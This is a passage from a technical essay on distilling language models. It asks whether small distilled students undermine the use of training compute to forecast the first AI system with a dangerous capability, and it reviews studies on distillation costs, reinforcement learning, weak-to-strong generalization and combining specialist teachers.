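Each scenario can be right for some purpose. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) treats the teacher's cost as negligible because the researchers had stored its probabilities in advance. That is reasonable for comparing two ways of training a student from the same teacher. An outsider who distils a commercial model is closest to the second scenario, except that they pay the owner's price for the answers instead of the cost of the computation.

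A company can also spread the compute used to train a teacher over many students. If it distilled fifty students like the one in the example, each one's share of the teacher's training would be 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and each student's total would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But training the teacher would still take 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however many students shared it, so the teacher's run is the one to look for when forecasting a first crossing.

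### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues used their law to find the best student of a given size for each compute budget, and compared it with what ordinary training would achieve on the same budget. Distillation was more efficient only when two conditions both held:

- The teacher already existed, or its developer had some use for it beyond a single distillation.
- The compute or data for the student stayed below a limit, which was higher for larger students.

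The limit exists because distillation gets a student more quickly to the lowest loss its size allows, but doesn't lower that minimum. Ordinary training also reaches the minimum if there is enough text, while distillation reaches it only if the teacher is exactly the right strength. The researchers suggest that a developer might do best to start with distillation and switch to ordinary text later.

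Below the limit, the savings in the paper's examples were moderate. Training a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 took about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and training one with 10 billion to a loss of 2.2 took about half. The paper reports these savings for the scenario that counts all of the teacher's compute. That contradicts its other results, so the figures probably belong to the scenario that counts only teacher inference.

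When the teacher's training compute was counted and the teacher had only one student, ordinary training gave a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute, except at very large amounts of compute, where the two were about equal. Busbridge and colleagues say this is to be expected, since otherwise training on a model's imitation of text would beat training on the text itself. The best teacher for a single student was also only slightly larger than the student. Nobody would build a teacher fifty times the student's size, as in the worked example, just to make that student. A company with such a teacher built it to use or sell, or to distil many times.

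This supports the claim that the first system with a new capability needs a large training run. If the capability depends on reaching a loss that no model has reached before, distillation saves compute only once a teacher exists, because training the teacher and then distilling it takes at least as much compute as training a model directly.

### A saving of 2,000 times

Comparisons that leave out more of the compute show much larger savings. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), who work for the computer manufacturer Lenovo, report in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an ordinary model of the same size.

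Their ordinary model is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens. Their distilled model is a version of Qwen3-8B that learned from 800,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, totaling 600 million tokens by their estimate. They count 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the teacher to produce the answers and 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for the student to train on them, or about 8.5 × 10²⁰ in total.

The comparison leaves out the teacher's training. It also leaves out the student's main training, since the student started as an already trained Qwen3-8B. With the student's main training included, the student took about 0.05 percent more compute than the ordinary model. Wani and colleagues' figure is a fair estimate of the compute needed to add reasoning skills when a good small model and a good teacher are both available. It helps in judging how little compute it can take to spread a capability,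 but it doesn't show that someone could have produced the student from nothing with 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### What it costs to consult a teacher

Even when the teacher already exists, distillation can take more compute than training without one. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares small language models trained with and without a teacher, and includes the teacher's forward passes in the compute total. Distillation needed less data, but in two of the three pairings it needed more compute than ordinary training to reach the same quality.

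The teacher's share of the computation is different when it grades answers the student has written. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) counts one training update and two further forward passes for the student, plus one forward pass for the teacher. With the usual approximations, that comes to 10N_S + 2N_T operations per token, where N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts. For a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion, the teacher accounts for about 44 percent of the total.

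A smaller teacher can reduce the total computation. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student did about as well on two sets of mathematics problems when its teacher had 4 billion parameters as when its teacher had 14 billion. The smaller teacher needs less than a third as much computation per token.

A teacher can also save more computation than it uses. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a student with 4 billion parameters that learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher while also training by trial and error. The student's answers became shorter, like the teacher's. After an early phase, each training step took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the teacher had to process every answer.

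### Later tests of the law

Two studies from 2026 confirm the capacity gap but dispute the finding that a teacher's loss, or any single score, determines how useful the teacher is.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. The teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on new text from the same source as the training data, whatever the teacher's size, as Busbridge and colleagues had found. It did not predict improvement on other kinds of text or on 15 question-answering tests. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's test scores by an average of 4.3 percent. After training on 300 billion tokens, the teacher was a much better model but raised the scores by only 2.8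 percent. The test scores were noisy, so small differences between teachers mean little.

A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, also improved the student by 4.3 percent. That would raise the student's average score from 40.1 percent to about 41.8 percent, but the teacher itself scored 43.2 percent. A developer who trained this teacher would already have a better model of the same size, so distilling it into one more student would be pointless. This agrees with Busbridge and colleagues on cost, although the two studies disagree about what makes a good teacher.

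Lu and Liu also trained the student on the actual next token alongside the teacher's probabilities, which usually worked better than the probabilities alone. Busbridge and colleagues used only the probabilities in their main experiments, so their results may understate the benefit of distillation, although they found little difference when they tested mixtures of the two.

In the other study, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the question to reasoning. They gave teachers extra mathematics training through reinforcement learning, then had them grade students' answers, using 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest student scored 40.8 percent on a mathematics test with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0 percent with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7 percent with a 14-billion-parameter teacher.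 Larger students could benefit from larger teachers, but generally only from those up to about the student's own size.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a teacher's score is enough to judge it by, training the same 7-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. One teacher had 3 billion parameters and scored 66.0 percent; its mathematics training was stopped partway through. The other had 1.5 billion parameters, completed its training and scored 63.6 percent. The student reached 77.5 percent with the lower-scoring teacher and 73.8 percent with the higher-scoring one.

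The results also suggest that training a teacher for just one student saves little in this kind of training. When teacher and student were the same size, the student's score after distillation was within half a percentage point of its score after reinforcement learning. The smallest student's best score with any teacher was one point above the 39.8 percent it reached through its own reinforcement learning, and that gain required reinforcement learning on a teacher six times larger. Each pairing was run only once, so a one-point difference could be due to chance.

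How much the capacity gap matters is less clear when students train on a teacher's written reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts earlier findings that the strongest teacher's reasoning is not always the best to learn from, and examines whether the usual tests reflect how people would choose and use a distilled model in practice.

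### Where a teacher can pay for itself

Image generation is an exception to the rule that training a teacher and distilling it into a single student takes more compute than training the student directly. Many image generators refine noise into a picture over a series of steps, which is slow. A one-step generator is faster but harder to train. *sDMD* (2026) reports that training a multi-step teacher and then distilling it into a one-step student took fewer processor hours than one recent method of training a one-step generator from scratch. Here the teacher learns an easier version of the task, and the student only has to learn a shortcut. A better method of direct training could reverse this result.

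The same could be true of a language task. If a small model struggled to discover a skill by itself but could easily copy it, training a somewhat larger teacher first might take less total compute than training the small model alone. But the teacher would still have the skill before the student did.

Scarce data can also change the result. Busbridge and colleagues mostly had enough text to avoid repeating it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that when a developer has plenty of compute but a fixed amount of text, distilling a model into another of the same kind can improve on the best ordinary training. As good text runs short, frontier developers may choose to distill from a teacher even when that uses more compute. Some of the largest training runs would then include distillation, and their lineage compute would be higher than the compute of the final run alone.

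### How far the law reaches

The law comes from small models. Training one with 12.6 billion parameters on 512 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute for the teacher in the worked example. If we apply the law to that example anyway, the student's loss is about 1.87, compared with 1.88 for ordinary training, a difference smaller than the law's error. This doesn't show that distillation would be useless at that scale, because nobody tested the law there.

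It also predicts loss rather than skill. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, performance on ordinary English tasks followed the loss closely, but most of their models did little better than guessing on school mathematics problems and a broad exam of academic knowledge. The study therefore can't show how well reasoning passes from teacher to student.

The method of distillation matters too. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that train on text the teacher wrote, but they aren't certain. Song and Zheng note that the relationships come from pretraining on existing text. Outsiders usually have only the teacher's written answers to work from, and they often want to add a skill to a small model that has already been pretrained.

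For dangerous capabilities, the law's main gap is that it doesn't estimate the compute needed to distil a single skill, which may be all a distiller wants. A student could learn to find software flaws from a few hundred million tokens of well-chosen answers and remain far behind its teacher at everything else. This could take much less compute than matching the teacher's overall loss. To measure it, researchers would have to distil a hazardous skill into students of several sizes, test each student with its safeguards off, and record the compute used for both teacher and student.

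## Whether a capable small model shows that a small training run could come first

A student model with a dangerous capability would prove that a small network can have it. This suggests what can be called the existence argument against using training compute for warning. Training is a search for parameter values that make a network good at something. If a student with 8 billion parameters can break into a well-defended computer network, some values of those parameters give it that ability. A developer with a small budget might have found such values without a teacher, and the first dangerous system could then come from a training run too small for anyone to watch.

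The argument combines three claims:

- A small network can hold the skill.
- A cheap training run can give a small network the skill by copying a teacher.
- A cheap training run can discover the skill with no teacher.

A distilled student shows that a small network can hold the skill and, if the student was trained with little compute, that the skill can be copied with little compute. Neither fact undermines warning of the first dangerous system, because there is nothing to copy until some system has the skill. The warning fails only if a training run that uses little compute can discover the skill without a teacher.

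### Why copying is easier than discovering

A capable small model shows that good parameter values exist, but it is little evidence of how much compute is needed to find them. A network with 1.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 24 billion possible settings. Training can't try them one by one, so it relies on feedback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the information from a teacher model's token-by-token feedback grows with the length of the answer, while reinforcement learning yields a roughly fixed amount per attempt.

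Trial and error also gives no useful feedback until the model sometimes succeeds. In the method DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer i receives a reward r. The training program then computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 answers are equally wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. When each answer has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of the 16 is right is

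$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

A group of 16 attempts has about an 81 percent chance of containing at least one success when each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and a 1.6 percent chance when each has a one in a thousand chance. Success quickly becomes rare on long tasks. A model that has an even chance at each of 20 steps completes all 20 about once in a million attempts, so about one group in 65,000 would contain a success. A teacher model that can already do the task can demonstrate every step. Developers without a teacher can start with easier tasks or reward partial progress, but they have to work out which easier tasks lead to the hard one.

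### The same base model with and without a teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares learning from a stronger model's outputs with learning through reinforcement. DeepSeek trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other made two or three passes through 800,000 examples generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

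| Model | Training method | AIME'24 (contest mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
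| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning alone on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME'24 but by under 3 on MATH-500, where both scored close to the maximum. Even the 7-billion-parameter distilled model beat the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model on AIME'24. A 7-billion-parameter network can evidently hold more skill in contest mathematics than DeepSeek's reinforcement learning produced in one over four times as large.

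The comparison is limited because DeepSeek does not report how much compute the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run took, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that small models trained this way need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

The abilities that the smallest student copied are also uneven. It solved three times as many AIME'24 problems as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 percent, but only about half as many programming problems. Its science score is not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion students started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which probably helped their mathematics scores.

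### Discovery in models of different sizes

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to copy, to models of other sizes. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 percent on AIME'24. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent and became R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. These runs and the 32-billion-parameter one each took roughly 10,000 steps, and the largest model learned by far the most. Size is not the only possible explanation, because the base models differed in age and training data, and R1-Zero could write longer answers late in its training.

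In earlier experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student later showed that a network of that size could have the skill, so the obstacle was discovering it through reinforcement learning.

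Qwen2-Math-7B is evidence on the other side. After reinforcement learning, this small model scored nearly three times as high on AIME'24 as its ordinary instruction-trained version, which scored 7.9 percent, and more than twice as high as GPT-4o. DeepSeek chose it because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning.

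That precaution matters because a model can learn from a teacher that its developer never chose. DeepSeek found that some web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add such text deliberately. "Reinforcement learning alone" therefore means only that the final stage had no teacher, and the base model may still have learned from earlier AI systems.

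### Teacher grading in Qwen3

In the comparison described earlier, from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), teacher grading beat reinforcement learning on AIME'24 in about a tenth of the processor time. Teacher grading also led on the following year's AIME problems, by 65.5 to 55.5 percent, and on LiveCodeBench, by 60.3 to 52.9. It led by about two points on both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

The experiment shows that a distilled student can keep improving by trial and error. It can't show what a small model would discover without distillation, because both versions started from a distilled student, which scored 55.0 percent on AIME'24.

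The Qwen team also measured the share of problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged, at 90.0 percent for AIME'24 and 83.3 percent for AIME'25. Teacher grading raised it to 93.3 and 86.7 percent. The team took this as a sign that a teacher expands what a student can solve, while reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each rise is just one more problem solved.

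*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by comparing a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained by reinforcement learning and another distilled from R1. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved only problems that the base model could already solve given enough attempts, while the distilled version solved problems beyond that range. If that holds generally, a small developer can't use reinforcement learning to get a skill that its base model lacks entirely. The developer could still turn a skill that works once in a hundred attempts into one that works most of the time, and for cyberattacks that improvement could make the model dangerous.

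### Small models from large training runs

A few months after R1, Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that was not one of its distilled models. Alibaba trained it on long worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning stage, it scored 83.8 percent on AIME'24, slightly above R1's 79.8. DeepSeek's 47.0 percent was clearly not the limit of what reinforcement learning could achieve with a model of this size.

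Qwen3-32B is a small model from a large training run. Like Qwen3-8B, it trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and the 6ND formula puts its training compute at about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3-Base is larger and uses more parameters per token, but it trained on only 14.8 trillion tokens and took about half as much compute, roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-32B also had indirect teachers, since earlier Qwen models generated trillions of its training tokens.

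Training a small network can still be a large run if the developer uses an enormous amount of text, and someone watching for large runs would notice it just as they would notice the training of a large network. The existence argument is persuasive partly because "small model" sounds like "small training run".

The opposite case, in which a small run adds the final ability to a strong base model, is more worrying for a forecaster. DeepSeek estimates that the reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into R1-Zero would have cost $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of V3-Base itself. Anyone who can download a strong base model might therefore add the final ability cheaply, possibly before the base model's own developer does. This could happen without distillation, and it would make the date of the first dangerous system harder to predict, even if observers knew about the large run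 that produced the base model.

### Small models that learn from their own answers

The strongest evidence that a capability could be discovered with little compute comes from methods in which small models search for solutions and learn from the ones that work. The first of these methods, rStar, involves no further training. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) describes how one small model explores a tree of partial solutions, making 32 passes for each problem. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a second small model then receives the beginning of a solution and has to finish it. If the two models reach the same answer, the solution counts as more trustworthy. Accuracy rises without supervision from a larger model, but each answer takes more computation. This is a form of amplification, and it can reveal abilities that a single quick attempt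 would miss.

The next version, rStar-Math, adds training. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains, a model with 7 billion parameters writes each step of a solution in words and in computer code, and running the code exposes faulty steps. The search finds steps that lead to correct answers, and Guan and colleagues, who developed the method, used the resulting solutions to train both the model and a second one that grades partial solutions. After four rounds of this on 747,000 problems, the small model scored 90.0 percent on the MATH test, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 53.3 percent of AIME problems, which would put it in the top 20 percent of the high-school students who compete.

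Training a small model on its own solutions is much closer to discovery than distillation is, but larger models did help. Guan and colleagues used the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to produce the solutions for the first round, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. The small model learned from its own solutions only after that. It also came out after o1-preview, so it caught up with a large developer's system rather than arriving first.

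The high scores also depend on search while the model is running. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as replacing model scale with search breadth. A small training run could therefore produce a dangerous system if its developer spent heavily on running it, and a forecaster who counted only training compute would miss that spending.

DeepSeek tried a similar tree search while developing R1 but could not use it to improve the model repeatedly. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and the limits the researchers placed on the search sometimes left it stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a model that could reliably judge a half-finished solution. rStar-Math shows that these problems can be overcome in mathematics when there are plenty of answers to check against, but not that the same approach works for long tasks in the real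 world.

A small model could in principle train itself on cyberattacks, because a program can test whether an exploit gives access to a practice computer. Most laboratory steps in biology have no such automatic check, because someone has to carry out the experiment. DeepSeek's researchers likewise expect reinforcement learning to go furthest on tasks with a reliable test of success. A small training run could therefore more plausibly be the first to produce dangerous capabilities in hacking than in biological weapons, at least with these methods.

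### A future method that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects small runs to become dangerous for another reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he predicts that a different kind of AI will replace language models. He thinks it won't depend on training data for its abilities, and an efficient version will need very little compute to go from random parameters to artificial general intelligence. Researchers could then test improvements very quickly, and he expects a sudden jump to superintelligence. If he is right, training compute would give little warning of the first dangerous system, whether or not anyone had distilled a model.

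Distilled models are weak evidence for this view because the view is about new algorithms. A student model learns by familiar methods from a teacher that needed a large training run, so it can't show what an unknown method would achieve without such a run. At most, a capable student answers the objection that the skill needs an enormous network. Byrnes doesn't base his prediction on distilled models. He regards distillation mainly as the reason it has become cheaper to run a model of a given quality.

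Byrnes infers from the history of language models that researchers get close to the best efficiency a method allows soon after they adopt it. He estimates that, apart from the switch to the present network design, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018. A new method that needed little compute might therefore become efficient quickly, leaving little time between its discovery and a dangerous system. Byrnes says he doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence either way, and it doesn't indicate when such a method might appear.

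A forecaster can reasonably assign some probability to a breakthrough of this kind. That probability should depend on research into new learning methods, and the release of another small distilled model is little reason to raise it.

### How much a student should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a student should matter. Let H be the claim that a cheap run could discover the skill without a teacher, and E the appearance of a small distilled model with that skill. Then

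$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the probability of seeing such a student if a small training run could come first, divided by the probability of seeing one if it couldn't. Small models often learn skills from teachers, so the two probabilities are usually close. Suppose a forecaster gives H a 5 percent chance, and expects to see such a student with 95 percent probability if H is true and 60 percent if it is false. Seeing the student should raise the forecaster's estimate of H to about 8 percent.

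A more surprising student should change the forecast more. If the forecaster had thought that such a small network almost certainly couldn't hold the skill, and had used 10 percent instead of 60, the chance of H would rise to 33 percent. A 1-billion-parameter model that could break into a well-defended network might justify a revision that large, but another student that does slightly worse than its much larger teacher would not.

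So a forecaster who expects a first crossing to take between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP should put only a little more probability below that range after seeing a student trained with 10²² FLOP match an earlier model's capability. The student doesn't justify lowering the bottom of the range to 10²². The results from reinforcement learning justify a larger adjustment. A forecaster who had estimated the compute needed for contest mathematics from models like GPT-4o would have set it far too high, because a new training method let a model with 7 billion parameters outperform them. OpenAI had already released o1 by the time DeepSeek published that result, but a small developer who found the method first might have led for a while.

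A student can also change what other developers attempt. Epoch AI suggests that when one laboratory achieves a breakthrough, others may put more effort into reproducing it because they know it can be done. They would learn from a small student that a small network is enough. For the skill the student already has, that encouragement comes after the first crossing, so it can only speed the skill's spread. It could bring forward the first crossing of a later capability if it led developers to look for ways to discover, with little compute, skills that no existing model can teach.

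## When a student surpasses its teachers

Students sometimes outperform their teachers, although the argument that distillation only speeds the spread of capabilities starts from the claim that a student gets its capability from a teacher that already has it. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, a student overtook a weak teacher. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports that students outperformed their teachers in mathematics and programming for three of four language models, though the margin can be as small as 36.2 against 35.3.

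A student can score higher than its teacher on average without gaining a new capability. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) divides a task's inputs into those the student handles at least as well as the teacher and those it handles worse. The student scores higher overall if its gains on the first group outweigh its losses on the second. So it could beat its teacher on average and still fail at the few steps that make an attack work. It could also be better at one dangerous skill despite a lower average score. To be the first system with that skill, it would also have to outperform every other existing system at it.

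### Errors that cancel out

A student that learns from many teachers ends up with the average of their probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here k is the number of teachers and f_i(y | x) is the probability that teacher i gives output y for input x. If the teachers make different mistakes, the right answer can be the most common one even though every teacher often gets it wrong. A student that always picks its most probable output then does better than any single teacher.

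Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained language models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result, never the rules or the board. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass that rating.

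Zhang and colleagues also proved when a student can surpass its teachers. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the student's expected score is an average of its teachers' scores, so it can't exceed the best of them. A low temperature helps only if the teachers' most common choice beats the best teacher's own play. This is true for a single teacher whose errors are random, and for several teachers who are each reliable in different situations and guess elsewhere. In the chess data, the moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, which the researchers think is why the 1500 model failed. Stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, and choosing the most common move can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

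The effect can be large when errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text that 100 simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. Each expert had 20 percent of the facts right, but the model answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) suggests a related explanation for why some distilled generators outperform their teachers: the teacher spreads its probability over everything in its training data, while the student concentrates on the most likely outputs.

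Removing errors matters most in long tasks. Suppose a teacher picks the right action 60 percent of the time at each of 20 steps, and its wrong choices are scattered. It would complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts. A student that always took the most probable action would, in this ideal case, complete it every time.

The student's better performance looks like a capability the teacher lacked, but anyone can get the same result by running the teacher at a low temperature. If the student learned from several AI teachers, having them vote on each action can produce it too. Testers who try these methods can therefore find the capability before the student exists. The student would surprise only those who had tested each teacher separately and at ordinary settings. Zhang and colleagues also say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what human experts could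 devise.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

A student can also beat its teacher because it was the better model to begin with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

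$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the large model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

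Burns and colleagues explain that the weak teacher only has to draw out what the large model learned in pretraining, not teach it new capabilities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the two models may have learned different things, so a student with 60 percent accuracy could reach 75 percent after training with a teacher at 70 percent.

Later work ties the effect to the student's pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 154 snapshots of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining, on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. The tasks involved judging how helpful or harmless an answer is. Roughly the first 15 snapshots failed to beat their teacher. Later ones beat it, and the gains then levelled off. The pattern was similar for 317 snapshots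 of a second model. In the paper's mathematical version of the problem, a student with no pretraining can't learn a hard concept even from correct labels.

There is also a theoretical limit to how far a student can get ahead this way. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that in simple networks the student's error falls at best in proportion to the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error tenfold could then reduce the student's a hundredfold, but under other conditions the student gains nothing.

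In most of this theory, the student has some advantage over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger constraints against overfitting, and training that stops before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. The last two don't require a bigger student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that a student with less training than its teacher can beat it by filtering out noise. But such a student only refines what its teacher had already learned, much as the chess models did.

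GPT-4's ability came from a very large pretraining run rather than from its weak teacher, so the claim that a student's capability comes from its teacher is false in this case. The conclusion about compute still holds, because anyone watching for large runs would have seen this one.

The date when a model becomes dangerous is harder to predict. A model might finish pretraining in January with a dangerous skill that no test brings out, and inexpensive training on mediocre examples might bring it out in June. If the model's parameters are public, someone other than its developer could do that training. Burns and colleagues caution that their large models were trained on a great deal of skilled human work, which may have made their abilities easy to bring out. Skills that exceed any human example may be harder to bring out.

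### Specialists combined in one model

Several developers now train separate specialist models and distil them into one. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The developer makes several copies of a general model and trains each copy by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering. The original model then becomes the student. It answers questions from every field, and the specialist in each question's field grades the answer token by token.

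Ma and colleagues first tried this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three specialists. In each field, they measured how much of the gap between the starting student and the specialist training had closed. In software engineering, for example, the student rose from 35.8 to 50.4 percent on a set of real programming problems, closing 95 percent of the gap to the specialist's 51.2. The average over the three fields was 94 percent. The student was slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field but much better than any of them across all three.

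The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the full 309-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores, in percent, for six of the 12 tests.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (contest mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
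| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools for a customer) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student outscored its best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, mostly by less than a point. On five of the 12, the best teacher was the student's own starting version, so those results don't show what the student gained from a specialist.

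Other developers have used more teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert teachers for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) applies the method to a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, using four specialist teachers.

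The method doesn't always work. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that, for Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics and dominated the training. Teachers also have to resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model, the student scored 45.6 percent on AIME 2025 instead of 51.5, and in one variant its score fell to below 1 percent. Someone trying to combine the best models of several rival companies would face this problem, and would also usually have only the models' written answers to work with.

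Combining specialists matters for warning because a dangerous task may need several skills at once. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw in a program and moving through a network undetected. One specialist succeeds at the first part 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and another specialist has the reverse rates. If the parts are independent, each specialist completes the attack 18 percent of the time. A student distilled from both that succeeds at each part 85 percent of the time is worse than each specialist at that specialist's own skill, but it completes the attack 72 percent of the time.

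Abreu and colleagues distinguish two ways a student can combine its sources. It may learn which source to follow on each subject, which works if experts write mostly about what they know. It may also join facts that no single expert has, as when one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born. Ma and colleagues tested each field separately, so their results don't show whether a student can complete a task that requires two specialists' skills.

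A student that combines specialists could therefore be the first single model with a dangerous capability. Tests of each specialist would not reveal it, so the developer has to test the finished model as well as its teachers. Two specialists working as a team might manage the attack earlier. A large training run would still come before the student. In Ma and colleagues' method, the specialists and the student start from the same general model, so if the skill needs a strong base, an observer will have seen that base in training.

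### Trial and error after distillation

Developers can train a distilled student further with reinforcement learning, which doesn't limit it to its teacher's level. Distillation also gives the student the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs to get started.

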